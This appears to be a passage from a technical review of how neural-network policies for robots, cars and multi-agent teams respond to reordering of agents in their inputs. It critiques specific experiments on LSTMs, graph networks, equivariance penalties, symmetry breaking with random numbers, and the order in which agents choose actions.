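Neither rule was best everywhere, and Brittain and colleagues could not explain why. The differences look larger when expressed as failures. In layout B, an average of 0.39 aircraft per episode had a conflict when the policy sorted by distance, compared with 0.68 when it sorted by time. That would be a serious increase in a safety task, but the 200 episodes show only how much results vary between tests, and two networks trained with the same sorting rule might differ by as much.

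### Measurements inside the trained LSTM

Everett and colleagues also examined what controls the 64-entry input gate in their closest-last network. They recalculated the gate without the neighbour's vector, then without the previous hidden state, and then without the constant bias term, and measured how much it changed each time.

In one scene with six neighbours, the average gate value started at about 0.3 and rose slightly but unevenly as the LSTM read closer neighbours. For the first neighbour, the hidden state was still zero, so the neighbour's own vector accounted for nearly all of the gate's value. The hidden state had a clearly larger influence on the gate for later neighbours.

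This influence is one of the two main causes of order sensitivity in an LSTM. Everett and colleagues report no measurements of the other, discounting by the forget gate, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown. It is also unknown how often a different order would change the robot's action.

They also reversed the nearest neighbour's velocity so that it moved away from the robot, and the input gate then opened less for that neighbour. They found a similar pattern in most of their randomly generated scenes. The LSTM had learned to give more weight to agents on a collision course, much as an attention network can. If it can do this wherever an agent appears in the list, that may be why the three sorting rules ended with similar rewards.

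### Success in crowds and on real robots

In simulation, the closest-last LSTM's success rate stayed above 95% with up to ten agents, based on 500 random scenarios for each number of agents. The success rate of an earlier system that received data on only the three nearest neighbours fell below 80%. The LSTM was also tested in ten trials with 40 agents each, four times as many as in any of its training scenarios. Of the 400 agents, 395 reached their goals, four trajectories ended in collisions and one agent got stuck.

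Much of the improvement over the earlier system came from the training method rather than the LSTM. When Everett and colleagues used the new method to train a network with slots for three neighbours, it performed about as well as the LSTM in the larger crowds. The LSTM did better with few agents, possibly because it did not need dummy data to fill empty slots.

Everett and colleagues then used the policy on real robots. Four multirotor drones swapped places, first in two parallel pairs and then by crossing through a common centre. A wheeled robot travelled at walking speed, 1.2 metres per second, past six pedestrians to a goal about six metres away. It estimated their positions with a laser scanner and cameras. Small errors in these estimates may have changed the order of pedestrians at similar distances, but the team did not measure the effect of any such reordering.

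They do not report testing the trained LSTM with its neighbours in random order. The network could still be highly sensitive to order despite good results with sorted lists, because the sorting rule keeps most other orders from reaching it.

### Noisy distances in a lane-change test

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Behavior Generation in Semantic Environments*, changed the order of the vehicles after training. In their simulation, a car has to move from the right lane of a motorway to the left lane. At most 12 vehicles are on the road, and the number varies between scenarios and falls as vehicles leave.

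Hart and Knoll compared two policies. A conventional feedforward network received the ego car's data followed by the data of the three nearest vehicles, sorted by distance. A graph network linked each vehicle within 50 metres to its three nearest neighbours and summed the information from those links, so the order of the list could not affect its output. They trained both policies with accurate distances, then tested them in 100 scenarios with and without noise in the sensed distances.

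| Network | Distances | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | accurate | 81.0% | 18.2% |
| Conventional | noisy | 70.0% | 28.2% |
| Graph | accurate | 81.6% | 11.1% |
| Graph | noisy | 80.4% | 12.6% |

The noise lowered the conventional network's success rate by 11 percentage points, but the graph network's by only about one. Hart and Knoll conclude that graph networks are more robust to changes in order.

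However, besides reordering the list, the noise changed the graph's links, which explains how it could affect the graph network at all. For the conventional network, noise can change which three vehicles count as the nearest. If a distant vehicle replaces a close one, the network receives no information about the close one and may steer into it. The 11-point drop may therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar order and missing vehicles. Choosing the three vehicles by true distance and then shuffling only those three would separate these effects.

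The size of the drop is also uncertain. If each percentage comes from 100 independent runs, an 11-point drop is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. The percentages have decimals, so there were probably more runs than scenarios, which would make the evidence stronger, but Hart and Knoll do not give the number of runs.

They object that a conventional network would have to see every possible order in training to handle arbitrary ones. But three vehicles have only six possible orders, and training a conventional network on all six would have shown whether the weakness came from its structure or from training only on sorted lists.

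The experiment is a realistic test of how policies cope with inaccurate sensors, because in a real car, errors in distance would also affect both which vehicles are chosen and their order.

### Measures of order sensitivity and of identical behaviour

Thakur and Singhal changed only the order of the agents. Their simulated robots share a reward for spreading out over landmarks, with one landmark for each robot. A central transformer policy receives every robot's observation and chooses each robot's action. It adds a learned identity embedding and a learned position embedding to each robot's data.

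Embeddings make such a network order-sensitive only if they are tied to positions in the list. Since the results change with order, at least one of the two embeddings must be tied to position, but the experiment does not show which.

For 200 episodes in each mode, the policy received the robots in normal, random or reversed order, with a new random order for each episode. Thakur and Singhal calculated three measures of order sensitivity. If $f(X)$ is the table of scores that the network gives to each robot's possible actions, the equivariance error for a reordering $P$ is

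$$E_{\text{eq}} = \lVert P^{-1} f(PX) - f(X) \rVert^2,$$

where $P^{-1}$ puts the robots back in their original order. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the action probabilities instead of the scores, and is zero when they are identical. Action disagreement is the share of robots whose highest-scoring action changes.

Three further measures detect action collapse, in which the robots all behave alike. Action diversity is the number of different actions chosen at a step divided by the number of robots, averaged over all steps. The same-action fraction is the share of steps at which every robot chooses the same action. Maximum action frequency is the share of all choices that went to the most common action.

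For example, suppose three robots choose [left, up, up] when the agents are in the normal order. With the agents in another order, they choose [left, up, left] after the outputs are returned to the normal order. Only the third robot's action has changed, so the disagreement is 1/3. The diversity is 2/3 in both cases, because the three robots use two different actions.

### Three robots and an equivariance penalty

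Random reordering changed 49.8% of the actions chosen by the standard policy. If every order was equally likely, one in six left the list unchanged, so the orders that moved robots changed about 60% of the actions.

A changed action is not always worse; two robots might swap landmarks and earn the same reward. The results tables give a single return (total reward) for each policy, so they do not show how much reordering reduced the reward.

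Thakur and Singhal then tried to reduce the sensitivity with an equivariance penalty. At each training update, they reordered the robots at random, calculated $E_{\text{eq}}$ and added $\lambda E_{\text{eq}}$ to the training loss. One version also had a term that encouraged the robots' action probabilities to differ from one another. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the return.

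| Training | Return | Actions changed by random order | Action diversity | Steps with all actions alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −34.7 ± 4.5 | 49.8% | 0.65 | 18.7% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | −41.8 ± 6.2 | 19.6% | 0.43 | 73.9% |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | −34.1 ± 17.1 | 11.2% | 0.38 | 87.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ and diversity term | −48.2 ± 20.7 | 15.0% | 0.40 | 82.6% |

The weaker penalty cut the share of changed actions from 49.8% to 19.6%, but the share of steps on which all three robots acted alike rose from 18.7% to 73.9%. The diversity term only slightly reduced this effect.

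The penalty allows collapse because a policy that gives every robot the same scores has an equivariance error of zero. A policy whose embeddings are all equal also has an error of zero, but its robots can still act differently according to what they observe.

Collapse could account for all of the improvement in action disagreement. If all the changed actions occurred on steps where the robots acted differently from one another, reordering changed about 61% of the actions on those steps without the penalty and about 75% with it. These are upper limits, since reordering could also change an action that all the robots shared. The published averages therefore do not show whether the policy became less order-sensitive on steps where the robots acted differently.

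The other two measures improved more. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the equivariance error fell from 0.293 to 0.009 and the KL divergence from 0.117 to 0.002. These figures can also be misleading. Halving all the scores divides the equivariance error by four without changing which action scores highest. The KL divergence was only 0.002 even though a fifth of the actions changed, which suggests that many decisions were close to ties. For instance, if two actions have probabilities of 51% and 49%, moving two percentage points from the first to the second reverses the choice, but the KL divergence is below 0.001.

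The robots are not necessarily wrong to act alike, since they should all move right if all the landmarks are on the right. It is also unclear from the returns whether collapse did harm. The policy with $\lambda = 0.05$ chose identical actions on 88% of steps, but its average return was almost the same as the standard policy's. With only three training runs and such large variation, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

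### Four robots and the best return

Thakur and Singhal also trained policies for four robots, with a single training run for each penalty. The lowest possible diversity is now 0.25.

| $\lambda$ | Return | Actions changed by random order | Action diversity | Steps with all actions alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −58.4 | 33.1% | 0.38 | 58.2% |
| 0.00025 | −65.0 | 36.9% | 0.43 | 29.3% |
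| 0.0005 | −43.1 | 12.1% | 0.30 | 81.1% |
| 0.001 | −66.7 | 31.0% | 0.37 | 57.5% |
| 0.01 | −28.0 | 0% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.05 | −82.0 | 0% | 0.25 | 100% |

They write that $\lambda = 0.0005$ gives the best return, but in their table the best return is at $\lambda = 0.01$, where they describe the policy as completely collapsed. They may have meant the best return among policies that had not collapsed, or one of the figures may be wrong.

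If the table is correct, a policy that ignored the robots' surroundings outscored every policy that responded to them, which is awkward for the whole experiment. This policy, trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, had a maximum action frequency of 1, so every robot chose the same action at every step of the test. The policy with $\lambda = 0.05$ also repeated one action throughout, but it had the worst return. The difference probably lies in which action each policy repeated. For example, staying still would leave the robots near the landmarks, while always moving in one direction would take them steadily further away.

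If one constant action beats all the other policies, none of them can have learned the task well. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much useful coordination a penalty destroys. It does show that, even together, a good return and low order sensitivity don't prove that robots have learned to coordinate.

Thakur and Singhal also conclude that larger teams need much weaker penalties. They say the useful values for four robots are two orders of magnitude below the value for three, but 0.0005 and 0.00025 are only 20 and 40 times smaller than 0.01. The results also do not follow a steady trend, since the policy with $\lambda = 0.001$ was less collapsed and more order-sensitive than the one with 0.0005, despite a penalty twice as strong. Each value had only one run, so chance could explain much of the pattern. Thakur and Singhal call the experiment a stress test, not a full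 benchmark.

A suggested alternative to a strong penalty is to build equivariance into the network. This would remove order sensitivity without rewarding identical behaviour, although such a network could still learn to give every robot the same command.

### What a sound reordering test should measure

A sound test must change only the order of the agents in the list. Each neighbour keeps its own data, any adjacency matrix is reordered to match, and each output goes back to the right agent. It is useful to run the same test on a network that is invariant by design, because its output should stay the same apart from rounding errors. If it doesn't, the test has changed something other than the order, as the noise in Hart and Knoll's experiment did.

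When agents have identity codes, changing the position of an agent's data in the list and changing its code require separate tests. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make both changes while training a model that controls teams of robots. They shuffle the order of the robots, keeping each robot's camera views, state and actions together, and assign the identity codes at random. Their model is still only approximately equivariant, because another embedding, which distinguishes a robot's camera views, stays tied to the position in the input.

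With up to five neighbours, researchers can test every order, since there are at most 120. With more, they can test a random sample and also search for the orders that cause the largest changes. The worst case matters as well as the average, because a single order that makes a car pull out in front of another is dangerous even if the other 119 are safe. If the program sorts neighbours by distance, researchers should also report separate results for swaps between neighbours at nearly equal distances, because these swaps are the most likely to occur on the road.

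The timing of the reordering matters if the network has a memory. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, shuffled the sensor readings of a single agent that had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. An ordinary network's score fell from 593 to 38, while their permutation-invariant network scored 472 before and 471 after. But when they reshuffled the readings every 25 steps, the invariant network's score dropped to 107, because it uses its memory of earlier steps to identify each reading and has to start again after each shuffle. The ordinary network's score would probably fall less if neighbours were reordered instead, because their vectors all have the same format, whereas a speed is meaningless in an input meant for an angle.

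A test should record both action probabilities and chosen actions, since either can mislead on its own. It should then run whole episodes from the same starting scenes under each order and compare collisions and reward, to show whether the changed actions do any harm. Repeating the test on several trained networks of the same design shows whether the result is typical of that design.

The test also needs to measure collapse. For teams, this means reporting action diversity and calculating disagreement separately for steps on which the agents act differently. For a single car, it means checking that decisions vary from scene to scene, because a car that always holds its speed would pass any reordering test.

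Such a test would be easy to run on the robot navigation LSTM because Everett and colleagues have released a trained policy. Each decision takes at most half a millisecond on a desktop processor, so running all 120 orders of five neighbours in 10,000 scenes would take about ten minutes.

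## Evidence that order or agent identity can help

Some researchers argue that ignoring order, or treating agents as interchangeable, has drawbacks, even though a reordering test counts any change in the output against the network. They claim that the order of a list can carry information, that networks reading neighbours in sequence can learn functions that simple pooling handles badly, and that identical agents sometimes need to take different actions.

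### Order that carries information

Suppose the ego car reaches a four-way stop, where drivers leave in the order they arrived. Three other cars are stopped there. The software adds each car to the end of its list when it first detects it, so the list records the order of arrival. The cars' vectors contain only position, speed and lane, which don't depend on that order. An LSTM could learn to tell from the list whose turn it is, but a pooling network cannot, because it computes the same sum for all six orders of arrival.

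The best solution is to put the order information into the vectors. If each car's vector includes its arrival time or its rank in the queue, an invariant network can use it. As Vinyals and colleagues noted, pairing each element with its position preserves the whole sequence. The vectors often contain this information already. For example, the distances of cars queuing in a single lane determine their order. Putting the information in the vectors is also safer. If a software update changes the order of the list, each arrival time stays with the right car, whereas the LSTM would get the order of turns wrong.

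This solution fails if the program cannot observe the needed feature. If the ego car arrives last, its sensors have not detected the other cars arriving, so the program cannot supply their arrival times. An LSTM would not help either, because the list would be ordered by something other than arrival time, such as the sensor's scan direction.

List order is useful in itself only when it reflects something that the vectors leave out. For example, a third-party perception module might rank cars by how dangerous they are but pass on only their positions and speeds. The programmer can then add each car's place in the list to its vector. This makes the network depend on list order, as position embeddings do, so it works only if the module always ranks cars by the same rule.

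### Links between neighbours

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Going Deeper into Permutation-Sensitive Graph Neural Networks* that pooling information from a node's neighbours cannot capture which of them are linked to each other.

A recurrent network can respond to particular pairs of neighbours, but a single order places only some pairs side by side. Huang and colleagues choose a few orders that together cover every pair, whereas Janossy pooling averages over every order. They arrange the neighbours in rings. A ring of six neighbours has six adjacent pairs, and three well-chosen rings cover all 15 possible pairs. Their network, PG-GNN, reads each ring in both directions and adds up the six results.

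The result is only approximately invariant. Every pair appears regardless of how the program initially numbers the neighbours, but longer sequences, such as A followed by B and then C, still depend on that numbering.

In one test, the networks had to count the triangles at each node, which means counting the links between its neighbours. The table shows the average error on two kinds of random graph. In a regular graph, every node has the same number of links.

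| Network | Ignores order | Error, random graphs | Error, random regular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (graph convolution) | yes | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| GIN (sum pooling) | yes | 0.219 | 0.342 |
| GraphSAGE | no | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Local Relation Pooling | yes | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| PG-GNN | approximately | 0.019 | 0.027 |

GraphSAGE's LSTM and PG-GNN both counted triangles better than graph convolution and sum pooling. But Local Relation Pooling, which Huang and colleagues class as permutation-invariant, came close to PG-GNN. It processes small subgraphs, which include the links between neighbours. A network therefore needs information about those links to count triangles, but it does not need to be order-sensitive.

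Order sensitivity seems to save computation. On a dataset of molecules, PG-GNN took about 7 seconds per pass through the training data, while a deep version of Local Relation Pooling took 72 seconds. However, Local Relation Pooling was more accurate, with an error of 0.223 compared with 0.282 for PG-GNN.

On real graphs, PG-GNN's advantage was small or absent. It had the highest accuracy on three sets of social networks, but its lead over the next best method was at most 0.8 percentage points, well within the variation between test splits. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it reached 82.8%, while an older method that uses no neural network reached 86.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on molecules to the fact that molecules rarely contain triangles.

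### Algorithms that work through a list

Xu and Veličković found much larger gains from reading messages in sequence. They trained graph networks to imitate the steps of classical algorithms on CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 algorithms, and tested them on inputs outside the training range. In an existing network, Triplet-GMPNN, they replaced the invariant operation that combines each node's incoming messages with an LSTM. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for some of the algorithms.

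| Algorithm | Purpose | Invariant network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickselect | find, say, the fifth-smallest item in a list | 0.5 | 87.1 |
| Heapsort | sort a list | 49.1 | 93.1 |
| Bubble sort | sort a list | 80.5 | 95.8 |
| Binary search | find a place in a sorted list | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| Matrix chain order | find the cheapest way to multiply several matrices | 91.7 | 25.1 |
| Average of all 30 | | 80.0 | 75.8 |

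The LSTM did better on eight of the ten algorithms that work through a list, but its average over all 30 was lower. The LSTM version ran out of memory on four algorithms, and Xu and Veličković used a simpler base network for those, so the gap between the two averages may not be due to the LSTM alone.

The benchmark orders the nodes meaningfully, for example by each item's place in the list, and gives each node its position as a feature. The invariant network therefore had the kind of rank information that would solve the four-way stop problem, but it scored only 0.5% on Quickselect. A network may not learn to use a feature even when the vectors include it.

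The LSTM version also benefited from the position feature, even though it already read the nodes in order. Removing the feature lowered its average score over 26 algorithms from 77.7% to 72.2%, but raised its scores on three of the four sorting algorithms.

Xu and Veličković also trained and tested the LSTM version on randomly ordered nodes. The average score over 21 algorithms fell only from 76.3% to 73.8%, but some individual scores changed much more. Depth-first search fell from 100% to 17.5%, while matrix chain order rose from 25.1% to 84.9%, so a fixed order can also hurt an LSTM's performance. The comparison omits Quickselect and Heapsort, where the LSTM gained most, because it covers only algorithms on which every version fitted in memory. It is therefore unknown whether those gains depended on the meaningful order.

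Neither study involved reinforcement learning. The gains on sorting may not carry over to traffic, because the cars around an ego car usually have no real order, unlike a list that an algorithm has to sort.

### Identical agents that need different actions

Suppose two identical cars reach opposite ends of a single-lane bridge at once. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither crosses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a minimal version of this problem, the XOR game. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 otherwise.

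If the agents share a policy and have identical observations, each takes the first action with the same probability $\alpha$. The actions differ if one agent takes the first action and the other takes the second, which can happen in two ways, so the expected reward is

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A deterministic shared policy has $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ and earns 0. The best shared policy has $\alpha = 1/2$, which means that each agent flips an independent coin, and it earns 1/2 on average. Agents with separate policies can earn 1, because one can always take the first action and the other the second. Fu and colleagues prove that training separate policies by gradually adjusting them towards higher reward can find such a solution.

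A shared network can also solve the game if each agent's observation includes its identity. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can then learn a different behaviour for each agent. But *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that when agents have different abilities and goals, what the network learns for one can interfere with what it learns for another. Cars that meet by chance at a bridge would also need a way to agree on which identity each one has.

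Identity is unnecessary if the agents' observations already differ. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) shows that sharing a policy does not lower the best possible reward if the agents are interchangeable and each observes the whole situation from its own point of view. In the paper's example, agents spread out over landmarks, and each observes the others' positions relative to its own. The result cannot hold when two agents' observations are identical, because the calculation for the XOR game then applies.

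Exact ties are rare on the road. If one car is 10 metres from the bridge and the other is 12 metres away, both can follow the rule that the nearer car goes first. Near ties are still risky, because small sensor errors could make each car treat itself as the nearer one.

### Breaking ties with random numbers

Randomness can break an exact tie, but private coin flips succeed only half the time. A public coin that both agents observe is no better if they share a policy, because their inputs are still identical.

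A public coin is useful when the agents have separate policies. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that such a team can solve the XOR game every time without exchanging messages, and use both solutions equally often. For example, agent 1 takes the first action and agent 2 the second on heads, and they swap on tails.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) solves the game with a shared policy. In its design, Diamond Attention, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 at every step and broadcasts it. When an agent combines information about its teammates, a mask removes those whose numbers are lower than its own. Information about the task remains available to every agent.

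If two agents draw 0.7 and 0.3, only the agent with 0.3 receives information about its teammate. The shared policy can learn to take the first action when no teammate is visible and the second when one is. The agents then always act differently, and which agent takes which action is random.

The method needs the numbers to differ. If each of $n$ agents broadcasts $k$ random bits, the probability that all their numbers are different is

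$$\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{2^k}\right).$$

Two agents choose different actions with probability 1/2 if they share one bit each, which is no better than private coin flips, and with probability 99.9% if they share ten bits each. Patil and colleagues prove that the corresponding success rate is the best possible in the general game, where $n$ identical players share $k$ bits each and must choose $n$ different actions.

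The experiments fit the theory. The table gives success rates when the agents take their most probable action and when they sample actions from the policy.

| Method | Two agents, most probable | Two agents, drawn | Three agents, most probable | Three agents, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX and five other methods | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention without the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
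| Diamond Attention with dropout instead | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so its failure shows that adding noise is not enough.

However, Diamond Attention did not learn a general solution. After training with two agents and three possible actions, it never succeeded with three agents, although random choices would succeed 22% of the time. Training did not converge with five agents and five actions, where random choices succeed only $5!/5^5 = 3.8\%$ of the time and so give the agents little reward to learn from.

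Patil and colleagues also trained the network in a StarCraft battle with five units on each side and tested it without retraining in a battle with eight. It won 49.7% of the larger battles, while the versions with no mask or with dropout won none. But it won only 83.2% of the battles it was trained on, while the other versions won 100%. They attribute the transfer to the random ranking, but units in a battle already differ in position and health, so tie-breaking may not be the reason. The mask also makes each unit practise with a varying number of visible teammates, which could itself prepare it for a larger team.

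In a food-gathering task, the version without the mask did about as well as the complete one. Patil and colleagues attribute this to new food appearing at random places, which gave the agents different observations even without the mask.

### Symmetry between the agents that act

Ignoring the order of neighbours does not cause the limit in the XOR game, because each agent there has only one neighbour. Replacing a pooling network with an LSTM would not remove the limit, since both agents would still apply the same weights to the same input. In a larger group of identical agents, each agent's neighbours all have the same vector, so reordering them leaves the list unchanged.

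An invariant network can also give agents different actions whenever their inputs differ. For example, each car at the bridge could go first if its distance is less than the minimum of its neighbours' distances. The minimum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, but the car at 10 metres crosses while the car at 12 metres waits. Diamond Attention doesn't depend on list order either, because each random number stays with its agent when the list is reordered.

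The limit comes from treating the acting agents themselves alike. Suppose an equivariant central controller $f$ computes action probabilities for a fleet in which two cars have identical vectors. If $P$ swaps those two cars, the input stays the same, so

$$f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X).$$

The two cars must therefore receive the same probabilities. If the controller draws their actions independently, it succeeds at most half the time in the XOR game. A central LSTM that reads the fleet as one sequence can avoid this, because a car's position in the sequence identifies it. Agents can also act alike without being forced to. For example, Thakur and Singhal's robot teams collapsed to one action under an equivariance penalty.

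This difficulty does not arise for a single learning car among drivers who follow other policies, because making its network invariant to the order of its neighbours doesn't force it to act as they do.

### The order in which agents choose actions

A central controller can also break ties by choosing the agents' actions one at a time. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) does this, showing each agent the actions already chosen. In the XOR game, the first agent can take either action and the second takes the other. MAT succeeded every time in Patil and colleagues' tests with two and three agents, as long as the team size stayed the same. The order in which agents choose is different from the order in which an ego agent's network reads its neighbours. Without a central controller, identical agents would have to agree on who chooses first, which Patil and colleagues point out is the same problem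 as breaking the tie.

*AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025) also trains the network to choose the order in which agents choose their actions. The designer picks the first agent, and after each action the network predicts which agent should choose next. In one test, six agents each controlled one joint of a simulated running robot. The average reward was 13,686 with the learned order and 11,970 with the original MAT.

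A version of MAT with adjusted training settings reached 12,778, so some of the gain may have come from the settings. The learned order's lead over this version is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (1,286 and 1,090). Among fixed orders, starting from the rear foot worked better than starting from the front. In four StarCraft battles, all three systems had median win rates at or near 100%, so a better order could have raised them very little.

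Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, remove the order of choosing. They argue that choosing in sequence can penalise an early agent for a later agent's mistake. In their example, two agents earn 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A, but lose 100 if the first chooses B and the second chooses A. If the first agent tries B before the second has learned to match it, training makes the first agent less likely to choose B again, and the team may settle for a reward of 1.

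Zhao and colleagues' Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer encodes the agents without position embeddings, pools the encodings into one shared vector and refines that vector over several rounds. All agents then choose their actions at once, each using the shared vector and its own encoding. In training curves from StarCraft, simulated robots and football, averaged over five runs, the system outperformed MAT and PMAT, another system that learns the order, in most scenarios. After fine-tuning it outperformed them in all scenarios, but fine-tuning also gave it additional training. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with AOAD-MAT.

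Removing the order brings back the problem of ties. The shared vector is fixed for any given scene, so, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the agents' choices in that scene cannot depend on one another. Two agents with identical observations would have the same encoding and shared vector, so they would earn at most 1/2 in the XOR game. For future work, they propose drawing the shared vector at random. Agents with different observations could then coordinate on one of several good plans, but agents with identical observations would still receive identical inputs, as they do with a public coin.
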